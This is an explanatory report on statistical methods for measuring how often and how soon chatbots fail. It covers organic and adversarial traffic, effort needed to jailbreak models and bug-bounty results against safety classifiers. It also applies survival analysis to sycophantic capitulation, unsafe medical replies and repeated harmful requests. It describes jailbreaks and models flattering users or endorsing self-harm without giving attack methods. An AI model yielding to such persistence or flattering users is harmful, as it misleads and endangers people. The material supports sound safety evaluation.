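The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of them. The study can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it. Its participants were paid volunteers, mostly young and, in India and Pakistan, mostly male, so the rates may not hold for other users.

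Failures are common if they are defined broadly. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a browser extension checked 6,674 chatbot replies to 45 participants over two weeks and flagged about two in five. It looked for common reliability problems as well as severe harms. At that rate, the average wait for the first flag would be two or three turns, which is almost no help in estimating the wait for an egregious failure.

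*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from cases in which a delusional spiral had already developed. It found sycophancy, such as flattery or excessive agreement, in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages, and signs of delusions in more than 45 percent of all messages, from users and chatbots together. Because of how the cases were selected, these figures can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary conversation turns into a delusional spiral.

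## What changes when users try to cause a failure?

Most people in the studies of ordinary use wanted things like health advice or working code from the chatbot, and their messages are organic traffic. Adversarial traffic comes from people who are trying to make the chatbot fail, for fun, for money or to get an answer it is supposed to refuse.

A small amount of adversarial traffic can cause most of the failures. Suppose 99.9 percent of turns are organic, and one in a million of these gets an egregious reply. The other 0.1 percent are adversarial and get one once in a hundred turns. The overall chance of a failure per turn is

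0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

That is 1.1 failures per 100,000 turns, and adversarial turns cause about 91 percent of them. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions changes.

| Change | Failures per 100,000 turns | Mean turns between failures | Share of failures from adversarial turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 91,000 | 91% |
| Adversarial share of turns doubles to 0.2% | 2.1 | 48,000 | 95% |
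| Organic failures become ten times as common | 2.0 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Organic failures become ten times rarer | 1.0 | 99,000 | 99% |

Doubling the adversarial share nearly halves the mean time to first failure, even though the model hasn't changed. Making the chatbot ten times more dangerous for ordinary users would have a similar effect, so an operator who saw only the mean could not tell which had happened. Making it ten times safer for those users would raise the mean by only 9 percent.

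### Attackers choose their inputs

The exponential distribution suits software whose users encounter faults by accident, but attackers look for faults deliberately. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked how far reliability theory could apply to deliberate break-ins, and found several reasons to expect the hazard rate to change during an attack.

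Attackers probably start with whatever they think is most likely to work. The hazard then falls as they use up their best ideas. But they also learn from failed attempts, which raises the hazard. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses passwords at random from a finite list and never repeats a guess. If there are 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. After 900 wrong guesses the chance is 1 in 100, and the last guess is certain to succeed. An attacker can similarly learn from a chatbot's refusal, even if they learn only that one wording doesn't work.

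The two tendencies may partly cancel out, in which case a constant hazard could still be a fair approximation. This approximation is more plausible for a system's owner than for any one attacker, because if many people attack one after another and each gives up fairly soon, the owner sees a long series of similar short attempts.

Adversarial traffic has no fixed operational profile, because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent new ones that neither they nor the owner had foreseen. Once somebody finds a weakness, further breaches may take little effort, so they come in clusters. Attackers may also stop because they got what they wanted or lost interest. If someone quits after three hours because success looked unlikely, it would be wrong to treat that person as typical of everyone still trying.

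### Effort instead of time

A computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a break-in, however weak its defences are. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed replacing time with the effort that attackers spend. Let E be the effort needed to achieve the next breach. The security function, which corresponds to the survival function, is

R(e) = P(E > e)

With effort in place of time, reliability R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an amount of effort e. The hazard is the chance of a breach with the next small amount of effort, given no breach so far. Unlike ordinary reliability, R(e) may never fall to zero. If some systems would withstand unlimited effort, the mean effort to a breach is infinite, so it is better to report the chance of a breach within, say, 100 hours of effort.

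Effort can include money, working time, experience and practice on a different system. Somebody who practises for 40 hours on a freely available model and then breaks a chatbot in one hour has arguably spent 41 hours, although the chatbot's operator can see only one.

To convert effort back into time, the operator has to know how much effort attackers spend per week. Suppose a chatbot has a constant hazard of one egregious failure per 1,000 hours of attack. If attackers spend 5 hours a week on it, the first failure will come after nearly four years on average. If they spend 2,000 hours a week, the average falls to three and a half days. Littlewood and colleagues preferred to measure resistance separately from the amount of effort, because resistance to a given effort is a property of the system, while the amount of effort depends on who wants to break in.

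The simplest model gives the probability of no breach as e^(−λΣeᵢ), where eᵢ is the effort of attacker i and λ is the breach rate per unit of effort. It treats a hundred people working for an hour each as equivalent to one person working for a hundred hours, which Littlewood and colleagues themselves found doubtful. Another objection is that an expert's hour should count for more than a novice's.

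When users try to cause a failure, the estimated time to first failure depends on who is trying. Suppose 99 novices and one expert each spend ten hours attacking a chatbot. If the novices average one success per 10,000 hours and the expert averages one per ten hours, together they would average 1.1 successes in 1,000 hours, or one per 910 hours. Without the expert, the estimate would be one per 10,000 hours. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) accounts for this by making the attacker's skill level an input, along with the system's known vulnerabilities, but this helps only if somebody can measure skill.

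People try harder to break a system if success would bring them money or fame, and they might not bother with a chatbot if a weaker one would give them the same answer. A long record without breaches may therefore mean only that few people tried. Attackers and owners can value the same breach very differently, so an owner can't easily predict how hard people will try.

### Students attack a university computer system

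Littlewood and colleagues suggested testing these ideas by having "tame" attackers try to breach a real system, preferably one with modest security, so that there would be enough breaches to study. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment of this kind at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers invited final-year computer engineering students to attack a network of 22 workstations while other people used it as normal. The students had to report what they did, how long it took and what they gained.

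Thirteen of the 22 students who came to the first briefing took part. Over seven weeks they filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first days. About two-thirds of the methods were standard, and the students mostly knew them already or could carry them out with existing software. Some students stopped once they had full control of the server, and seemed disappointed that it had been so easy.

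The breach rate from the first week would thus have been much too high an estimate for the rest of the experiment. But people were also losing interest, so the later decline in reports doesn't show that the system had become harder to break into. The researchers tried to revive the experiment by announcing a deadline.

Effort was hard to measure. Some students left out planning time, and the researchers found no way to quantify differences in experience. In one attack, a program ran for about 24 hours on 22 machines. The effort could be counted as the student's own working time, one day of waiting, or 528 machine-hours. None of these figures includes the large amount of work the student saved by using software that somebody else had written.

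Even the number of breaches was unreliable. Some students reported two linked successes as one breach and others as two, and some did not count a partial success. Olovsson and colleagues concluded that the totals were not particularly meaningful by themselves. The students also faced no real punishment if the system's owner caught them, so they may have behaved differently from criminals.

Data from this and similar experiments led Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, to hypothesize that attackers go through three phases. They first learn about the system, and any breach in this phase is mostly luck. They then try standard attacks, which are much more likely to succeed. Finally, they have to invent new attacks, and success becomes rare again. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on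 attacker behavior*, report that the times between breaches in the standard-attack phase were exponentially distributed, so the usual reliability models might apply to that phase.

That is encouraging, but only for the middle phase. Suppose an attacker's hazard is 0.01 per hour for the first 10 hours, 0.1 per hour for the next 20, and 0.01 per hour from then on. About 88 percent of attackers who persisted would succeed within 30 hours. The rest would need another 100 hours on average, compared with 10 hours at the middle-phase rate. An operator whose chatbot has withstood all the standard attacks needs to know about the last phase, but that phase has the fewest successes to analyse.

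### How much effort it takes to break a chatbot

Official testers usually report the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets a model to answer most of the harmful requests in a category. Getting a single egregious reply may take much less effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

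The institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse, including weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second. The expert used an already public weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack on the second, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent finding that weakness. This hardly matters to somebody choosing between the two models, since real attackers can use public work too.

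The improvement does not apply to all models or all kinds of harm. For a single model, the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The UK AI Security Institute found that differences in models' general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes stronger safeguards mostly to the effort that companies put into them.

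More recent models have not clearly become harder to break. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. We can't compare these times directly with the seven hours for biological misuse, because companies defend the two areas differently.

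Calendar time is harder to interpret. In June 2026 a security researcher got past the filters of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in less than 48 hours, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). The researcher therefore worked for less than 48 hours, but that figure does not include the hours of anyone else who tried and failed.

A successful attack can also change the system. By 1 July Anthropic had redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, a model that screens messages for harmful content. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocked the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls in more than 99 percent of cases. Measurements from before the change would say little about that jailbreak's chances afterwards. Even so, an attacker who tried hundreds of times might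 still get through. (Topol's experiment with repeated harmful requests tests this kind of persistence directly.)

### What a bug bounty can measure

Anthropic has published more detailed figures from bug bounties, in which it pays outsiders to find weaknesses. For the first bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it received 800 applications and invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. A failure rate per hour would therefore be uncertain by a factor of more than two, even if everyone agreed on the number of failures.

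*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The last column of the table below gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated as if the discoveries were independent.

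| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Average queries per vulnerability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

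The averages improve nearly fourfold from the first version to the last, but the intervals overlap widely. Even if the two versions were equally vulnerable, the last would have at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15 percent of the time.

The classifiers also protected different models, and for the two later versions Anthropic replaced four of the questions, gave testers practice questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. The practice questions and higher reward should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which strengthens the case that the later versions really improved. The replacement questions could have made vulnerabilities easier or harder to find.

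The one vulnerability found in the production version took its finder 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure omits the time spent by testers who found nothing, much as a list of only failed chatbots omits those that haven't failed yet. The 1,736-hour total is a better estimate of the effort per discovery, though it is very imprecise because it is based on a single discovery.

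Neither figure predicts how long a better-funded group would need. Even if the finder had received the full $35,000, Anthropic would have paid about $20 per hour of testing, and a government or criminal group might pay far more. Nobody in the bounty had got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in the required detail, but experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

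The failure rate per query depends partly on how many hopeless queries testers send. The production version's testers sent about 114 queries an hour between them. If they had used software to send ten times as many, and the extra queries were all hopeless, the rate would have fallen about tenfold without the chatbot becoming any safer. Measuring in hours is less sensitive to this, but it doesn't account for the advantage that automated tools give.

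### Separate rates or a blended rate

An operator can publish one failure rate for all traffic or separate rates for organic and adversarial traffic. The combined rate is simpler, and it is a reasonable measure of how often the service produces egregious replies, whatever the user intended. But it may rise or fall just because attackers arrive or leave. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that one model can't cover both accidental and deliberate breaches unless somebody knows how much effort attackers put in over time.

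For most decisions, separate organic and adversarial rates are more useful than a blended rate, which can't be split into the two by itself. A parent worried about a child in distress needs the organic rate. For weapons instructions, the adversarial rate matters more, because the people most likely to use them are also likely to keep trying after a refusal.

It is hard to tell which users are trying to cause a failure. A novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner might all ask about poisons in the same words. Someone who rephrases a question after a refusal may be attacking the chatbot or may have been misunderstood. Researchers also differ in how they handle these users. Anthropic's study of conversations that distort users' judgment filtered out people with malicious intentions, while OpenAI's study of ChatGPT listed no such exclusion.

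Anthropic had to separate attackers from other users even in its bug bounty. It had invited everyone to attack, but some might have been using their access for other purposes. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time. The production version refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so the threshold was about a hundred times the normal rate. This threshold may work well for a bounty, but it could miss a skilled attacker who rarely triggers a refusal.

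Small sorting errors can have large effects. In the example at the start of this section, a million turns would include about 1,000 adversarial turns with 10 failures and 999,000 organic turns with one failure. The next table shows what the operator would report on average.

| Quality of sorting | Organic failures per 100,000 turns | Adversarial failures per 100,000 turns | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
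| Perfect | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Misses 10% of adversarial turns | 0.20 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Also labels 1% of organic turns as adversarial | 0.20 | 83 | 1.1 |

Counting a tenth of the adversarial turns as organic doubles the apparent organic failure rate, because those 100 turns contain as many failures as all the organic turns combined. Mislabelling 1 percent of organic turns as adversarial cuts the apparent success rate of attacks to about a twelfth, because it adds nearly 10,000 mostly harmless turns to the 900 adversarial turns correctly identified.

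The errors may also favour the operator. If reviewers assume that anyone who got an egregious reply must have provoked it, the organic rate will be zero by definition. Reviewers should therefore classify the user's messages without seeing the chatbot's replies, and use the same rules whether or not the conversation failed.

Some failures will remain unclear, so the operator can report the organic failure rate as a range. Suppose a million turns include 11 failures, of which eight are clearly adversarial, one is clearly organic and two can't be classified. The organic count is then between one and three, which gives an observed organic rate of 0.1 to 0.3 per 100,000 turns if we ignore the much smaller uncertainty about the number of organic turns. With so few failures, chance would widen the range further.

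## How does survival analysis measure time to failure in conversations?

Survival analysis can show where in a conversation failures happen, which a failure rate per 100,000 turns doesn't show even if the operator has sorted the traffic perfectly. Doctors use this branch of statistics to study the time until a disease returns, and engineers use it to study the time until a machine breaks. It also uses data from censored conversations, which are those that end before any failure.

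### Ten conversations

Suppose an assessor watches ten conversations with an unusually bad chatbot for up to eight turns each. The chatbot fails in three of them, at turns 2, 4 and 7. Two users leave after turn 3 and one after turn 5, all without a failure. The other four conversations have no failure by the end of turn 8, when the assessor stops watching.

Seven of the ten had no failure, so a naive estimate of eight-turn survival is 70 percent. That estimate counts the three users who left early as having completed eight turns without a failure. Dropping those three gives four out of seven, or 57 percent, but ignores their 11 failure-free turns.

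The Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958, counts each conversation until it first fails or ends. At every turn, the assessor divides the number of failures by the number of conversations still being counted to get the hazard at that turn. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each turn without a failure gives the survival curve.

| Turn | Conversations under way | Failures | Left without failing | Hazard | Survival |
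|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 (end of test) | 0 | 0.62 |

The estimated probability of getting through eight turns without a failure is (1 − 1/10)(1 − 1/7)(1 − 1/5), or about 62 percent. With only three failures, the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 21 to 86 percent. The hazard seems to rise from 10 to 20 percent, but each figure comes from a single failure.

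A constant-rate estimate divides the three failures by all 56 turns observed, which gives 5.4 percent per turn. The chance of surviving eight turns is then (1 − 3/56)⁸, or 64 percent, close to the Kaplan-Meier figure. The constant rate also gives a mean time to failure of about 19 turns and a 33 percent chance of surviving 20 turns. The Kaplan-Meier curve gives neither, because the data stop at turn 8. It also gives no median, because it never falls to 50 percent.

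The restricted mean survival time can still be calculated. It is the average number of turns until a failure or a fixed limit, whichever comes first. For the ten conversations, with a limit of eight turns, it is 6.7 turns.

Averaging time to failure over only the chats that failed can rank chatbots in the wrong order. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 patients with mental health problems, who each talked to three chatbots for up to 20 turns per chat. A chat ended as soon as a judge, also GPT-5.2, decided the chatbot had crossed a boundary, for example by promising a patient they would definitely be fine. The table shows the results when the patients followed a planned escalation. Its last column is a restricted mean, which counts each chat without a breach as 20 turns.

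| Chatbot | Chats with a breach | Average turn of the breach | Restricted mean (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 98% | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.7 | 11.2 |

Among the breached chats alone, Grok-3 fails soonest. When all chats are included, DeepSeek-chat fails soonest and Grok-3 ties with Gemini. The main finding of Cheng and colleagues holds either way. When the simulated patients adapted their pressure to the chatbot's replies, the average turn of the breach fell from 9.2 to 4.6 among breached chats, and the restricted mean across all chats fell from 10.6 to 6.5.

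### Users who leave because the conversation is going wrong

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that users who leave would have faced the same risk of failure as users who stay. A fixed limit of eight turns doesn't violate this assumption, because it applies to every conversation regardless of how it is going. The assumption can fail when users choose to leave, since they may do so because the conversation is going badly.

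Of the ten conversations, four would have survived eight turns if all three users who left early would otherwise have received an egregious reply by then, and seven if none of them would have. The data alone therefore show only that eight-turn survival is between 40 and 70 percent, and the naive estimate of 70 percent assumes the best case.

Suppose 1,000 conversations reach turn 3. In 100 of them, the chatbot has begun to encourage a delusion and will give an egregious reply at turn 4 if the user stays. Its replies are already so strange that 80 of these 100 users leave before then. If no other users leave and no other conversations fail, the assessor sees 20 failures among 920 conversations at turn 4, a hazard of 2.2 percent. If everyone had stayed, the hazard would have been 10 percent.

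About 2 percent of conversations contain a failure, and this is the figure to use for counting the failures users actually received. The 10 percent figure describes how the chatbot would behave if users didn't leave early. If an operator redesigned the app to keep people talking, failures could rise fivefold without any change to the model.

The bias can also go the other way. Someone who wants a recipe may leave satisfied after two turns, while someone in a crisis may talk for hours. The later part of the survival curve then mostly reflects people in crisis, and would overstate the risk of failure for people who want recipes.

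Reweighting can sometimes correct the bias. If a grader can recognize the 100 troubled conversations at turn 3, the assessor can count each of the 20 that continued as five. That gives the correct total of 100 failures in 1,000 conversations. Reweighting works only if the warning signs are visible in the transcript and the users who stayed resemble those who left. Testing with simulated users avoids the bias because they never leave early, but it can't measure how often real users do.

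### The hazard at each turn

A discrete hazard shows whether the next reply is riskier at turn 20 than at turn 2. An operator deciding whether to cap conversation length, as Microsoft did with Bing, would want to know this. There is some reason to expect the risk to rise. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its safeguards became less reliable over long conversations.

The hazard differs from the share of replies that are bad at a given turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) used 4,000 three-turn conversations to test how often models gave unsafe medical guidance to users who said they intended to treat themselves.

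| Turn | Share of all replies that were unsafe | Hazard of a first unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 53.7% (1,565 of 2,915) |
| 3 | 53.1% | 16.6% (224 of 1,350) |

The later hazards cover only conversations whose first reply was clearly safe. More than half of all third replies were unsafe, but most of those unsafe replies came in conversations that had already failed. A conversation that was still safe after two turns had about a one-in-six chance of failing at the third. By then, conversations with the more vulnerable models had mostly failed already, so this figure doesn't show that the models became safer as conversations went on. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the share that later failed ranged from 24.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

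To study several influences on the hazard at once, an analyst can make each turn a row of data, labeled 1 if the first failure happened there and 0 if it didn't. The ten conversations give 56 rows, three of them labeled 1. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of failing depend on the turn number and on features such as the topic.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used survival analysis on 84,540 simulated runs with eight models. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the model chose between waiting and eating, and eating early counted as failure.

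About 6.2 percent of the runs ended at the first step. The paper says 17.6 percent ended early, but its count of 14,025 early endings is 16.6 percent of the runs. It may have averaged over experimental conditions of unequal size. It also reports a median time of about 17 steps for the runs that failed, which conflicts with its restricted mean of 16.47 steps for all runs. If half the failures had come at step 17 or later, the restricted mean would have been above 17, so early failures must have been more common than that median suggests.

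GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's peaked early and again near the end. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated a separate baseline for each step, which can capture two peaks, whereas a Weibull hazard can only rise, fall or stay constant.

The models' assigned roles had the largest effects. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating by 8.65 compared with playing an adult. If the adult's hazard at some step were 0.5 percent, the child's would be about 4.2 percent. Letting models see what others had chosen made almost no difference, and requiring them to question themselves before choosing raised the odds by 10 percent. Without assigned roles, nearly every run lasted all 20 steps, so much of the apparent inconsistency may have come from models playing their roles well.

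### What makes a conversation fail sooner

Operators may also want to know which features of a conversation go with a higher risk, and by how much. The Cox proportional hazards model answers this without assuming any particular shape for the hazard over time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at turn t, x is a feature such as the user's age group, and e^β is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 3 for teenagers would mean three times the adult risk at every turn. The model makes a strong assumption that this ratio stays constant throughout the conversation. If a new filter halved the hazard for the first ten turns and doubled it afterwards, a single ratio near 1 could hide both effects.

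An accelerated-failure-time model estimates how much sooner a conversation fails by multiplying the time to failure instead of the hazard. If the factor for teenagers were 0.5 relative to adults, any given share of their conversations would fail in half as many turns. For example, if half the adults' conversations had failed by turn 40, half the teenagers' would have failed by turn 20. The model is usually written log T = μ + σε, where T is the time to failure, μ depends on the conversation's features, σ sets the spread and ε is random. It doesn't require a constant hazard ratio, but the analyst has to choose a family of distributions for T, such as the Weibull.

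Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, compared these approaches on 36,951 turns with nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each conversation began with an academic question that the model answered correctly. They then sent up to eight follow-ups meant to make the model change its answer, ranging from "Are you sure?" to false claims of expertise. They counted the model's first wrong answer as the failure event and censored conversations that had none by turn 8.

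The researchers measured how much the meaning of the user's message changed from one turn to the next. For GPT-4o, abrupt changes multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 in the Cox model and cut the expected time to failure to about 15 percent of what it would otherwise have been in the accelerated-failure-time model. But the effect of abrupt changes varied over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the fuller one), so the proportional hazards assumption failed for one of the most important variables. It failed more clearly for the terms that let the effect differ between language models (p = 0.003). The ratio of 4.7 is therefore an average that may be wrong for any particular turn. Since the follow-ups came from eight fixed templates, an "abrupt change" may partly reflect which template came next.

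More surprisingly, the total change accumulated over a conversation seemed to protect against failure. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as the topic drifts. However, a conversation that fails at turn 1 has no accumulated change, while one that lasts eight turns has had many chances to accumulate it, so longer survival could itself produce the association. This is a serious problem for the accelerated-failure-time model, which uses summaries of whole conversations. The Cox model compares conversations at the same turn, but those that have already survived several abrupt changes may involve easier questions. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

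The models' accuracy scores also need careful comparison. All the models ranked conversations well, and the best put 87.4 percent of comparable pairs in the right order. The accelerated-failure-time models appeared far better on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, at about 0.18 against 0.34 for the Cox models. But giving every conversation a 50 percent chance of failure would score 0.25, so the Cox figure is worse than an uninformed guess. One model scored a perfect 0.000 at turn 8, which is implausible because 52 of the 140 test conversations had not failed. The calculation may have dropped those 52 at the last turn, which would let a model score perfectly by predicting that every conversation fails.

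Li and colleagues also used a survival curve to warn of upcoming failures. At turn t, the chance of failing within the next two turns is 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). For the ten conversations, that chance is 1 − 0.77/0.90, or 14 percent, after turn 3. Their monitor warned of the failure in advance in 76 percent of the 88 test conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also warned of a failure in 19 percent of the 52 that did not fail. It is unclear how they chose the 140 test conversations, since a fifth of the dataset would be at least 800.

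Those results would be useful when most conversations fail. If only one conversation in 100,000 failed, the same monitor would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every correct warning.

### Different kinds of failure, and repeated ones

Chatbots can fail in several ways, and one kind of failure may end the observation before another can occur. Statisticians call these competing risks. Methods for competing risks estimate how often each kind of failure comes first.

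In the simulated therapy chats, about half the recorded breaches were promises of certainty. Statements approving of self-harm, the most serious kind, were much less common. But every chat stopped at its first breach, so if a chatbot told a patient at turn 5 that nothing could go wrong, there was no way to see whether it would have endorsed self-harm at turn 12.

Suppose each turn carries an 8 percent chance of false reassurance and a 0.5 percent chance of endorsing self-harm. If chats stop at the first breach of either kind, about 4.9 percent of 20-turn chats will end with an endorsement of self-harm. If they continue after false reassurance, and it leaves the later risk unchanged, 9.5 percent will contain such an endorsement. The first figure comes from the cumulative incidence,

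F(t) = sum over turns u up to t of S(u − 1) × h(u)

where S is the chance of having had no breach of any kind and h is the hazard of endorsing self-harm. An analyst could estimate the 9.5 percent by treating false reassurance as censoring, but only on the assumption that the two risks are independent. That seems doubtful, since a chatbot that has already given in once may be more likely to give in again. For egregious failures, it is better to let the test continue after minor breaches.

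Recurrent-event methods estimate how many more failures follow the first one. In *TAF-MED*, 2,864 conversations had at least one unsafe reply, and together they had 5,697, or about two each. The average number of unsafe replies per conversation rose from 0.26 after the first turn to 0.89 after the second and 1.42 after the third. A survival curve leaves out everything after the first failure, so it would not distinguish a chatbot that makes one dangerous suggestion and corrects itself from one that keeps making them.

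### Falling hazards in repeated attacks and long tasks

A frailty model accounts for unrecorded differences in risk by giving each conversation a hidden multiplier Z, so that its hazard is Z × h₀(t). The average hazard can then fall even if no individual hazard does, as in the earlier example of safe and risky conversations.

In one experiment, Topol sent 60 harmful requests to three small models, repeating each request word for word until the model complied or had answered ten times. The requests were split equally among misinformation, illegal activities and general harm.

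| Model | Survival after 5 tries | Survival after 10 tries | "Median" in the paper | True median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | More than 10 tries |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 | Between 6 and 10 tries |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 | More than 10 tries |

The medians in the paper's table appear to cover only the successful requests, of which Llama had six. They can't be survival medians, because a survival median is the try by which half of all requests have succeeded, and nine-tenths of the requests to Llama never did. Reading them as survival medians would wrongly suggest that requests to Llama usually succeed by the second try.

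Phi-3's hazard averaged about 11 percent per try over the first five tries and 3 percent over the next five. Topol describes the model's safeguards as weakening during the early tries and suggests that resetting the conversation might help. It is unclear from the paper whether each retry began a new conversation. If it did, the model had no memory of earlier tries, resetting would change nothing, and the hazard fell because the easiest requests had already succeeded. For example, if half the requests worked on 30 percent of tries and the other half on 1 percent, survival would be 0.56 after five tries and 0.47 after ten, almost exactly matching Phi-3's curve without any change in the model.

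The paper also suggests that a model like Phi-3, with a high but rapidly falling hazard, may suit brief, monitored interactions. That seems backwards, because most of its failures come early. Phi-3 was less resistant than Llama and Qwen. A log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, found a significant difference between Phi-3 and each of the other two (p < 0.0001), but not between Llama and Qwen (p = 0.48).

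Repeating a request also increases the effect of grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of refusals, independently each time, then within ten tries it would flag 9.6 percent of requests that never succeeded. These false flags alone could account for Llama's apparent failures.

The same difficulty affects Toby Ord and Gus Hamilton's debate about whether AI agents have a constant hazard. Both used data from METR, where "time" means something different than it does for a chatbot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, not by how long the agent runs. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

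Ord originally proposed, in an essay Forethought published in May 2025, that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole. If the risk per minute of human time is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which was within the margin of error of that prediction.

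Human performance fitted the proposal less well. People succeeded on about half the tasks lasting 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of those lasting 12 hours. A constant hazard would predict 0.4 percent at 12 hours. The essay gives 6.25 percent, an arithmetic error that makes the contrast look smaller. Ord noted at the time that mixing people of different ability could produce this pattern.

Ord gave up the proposal of a constant hazard because Hamilton's Weibull fits of January 2026 showed falling hazards. Switching to a Weibull curve matters most when high reliability is required. An agent with a one-hour 50 percent horizon would have a 99 percent horizon of about 52 seconds under a constant hazard, but only 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with the typical shape of 0.6. The Weibull curve is more favourable on longer tasks. At two hours, the agent would succeed 35 percent of the time instead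 of 25 percent. Humans had a shape of about 0.37, so their success fell off even more slowly.

However, nobody had recorded when the agents failed. Each task gave only a success or a failure at one length, and the curve came from comparing different tasks. Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such a curve can't show that the hazard falls during a task. If tasks differ enough in difficulty, a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any true within-task shape of 0.6 or higher, including those with a constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard in every task, the fitted shape was 0.53.

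Running each task more than once can help. Under a Weibull model with frailty Z, scale s and shape k, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this:

e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

Succeeding twice on a task of length t is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The factor is 2 for a constant hazard, larger for a falling one and smaller for a rising one. It was about 1.2 for GPT-5 in the older of two METR datasets. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and found evidence of a rising one for all five leading models in that dataset.

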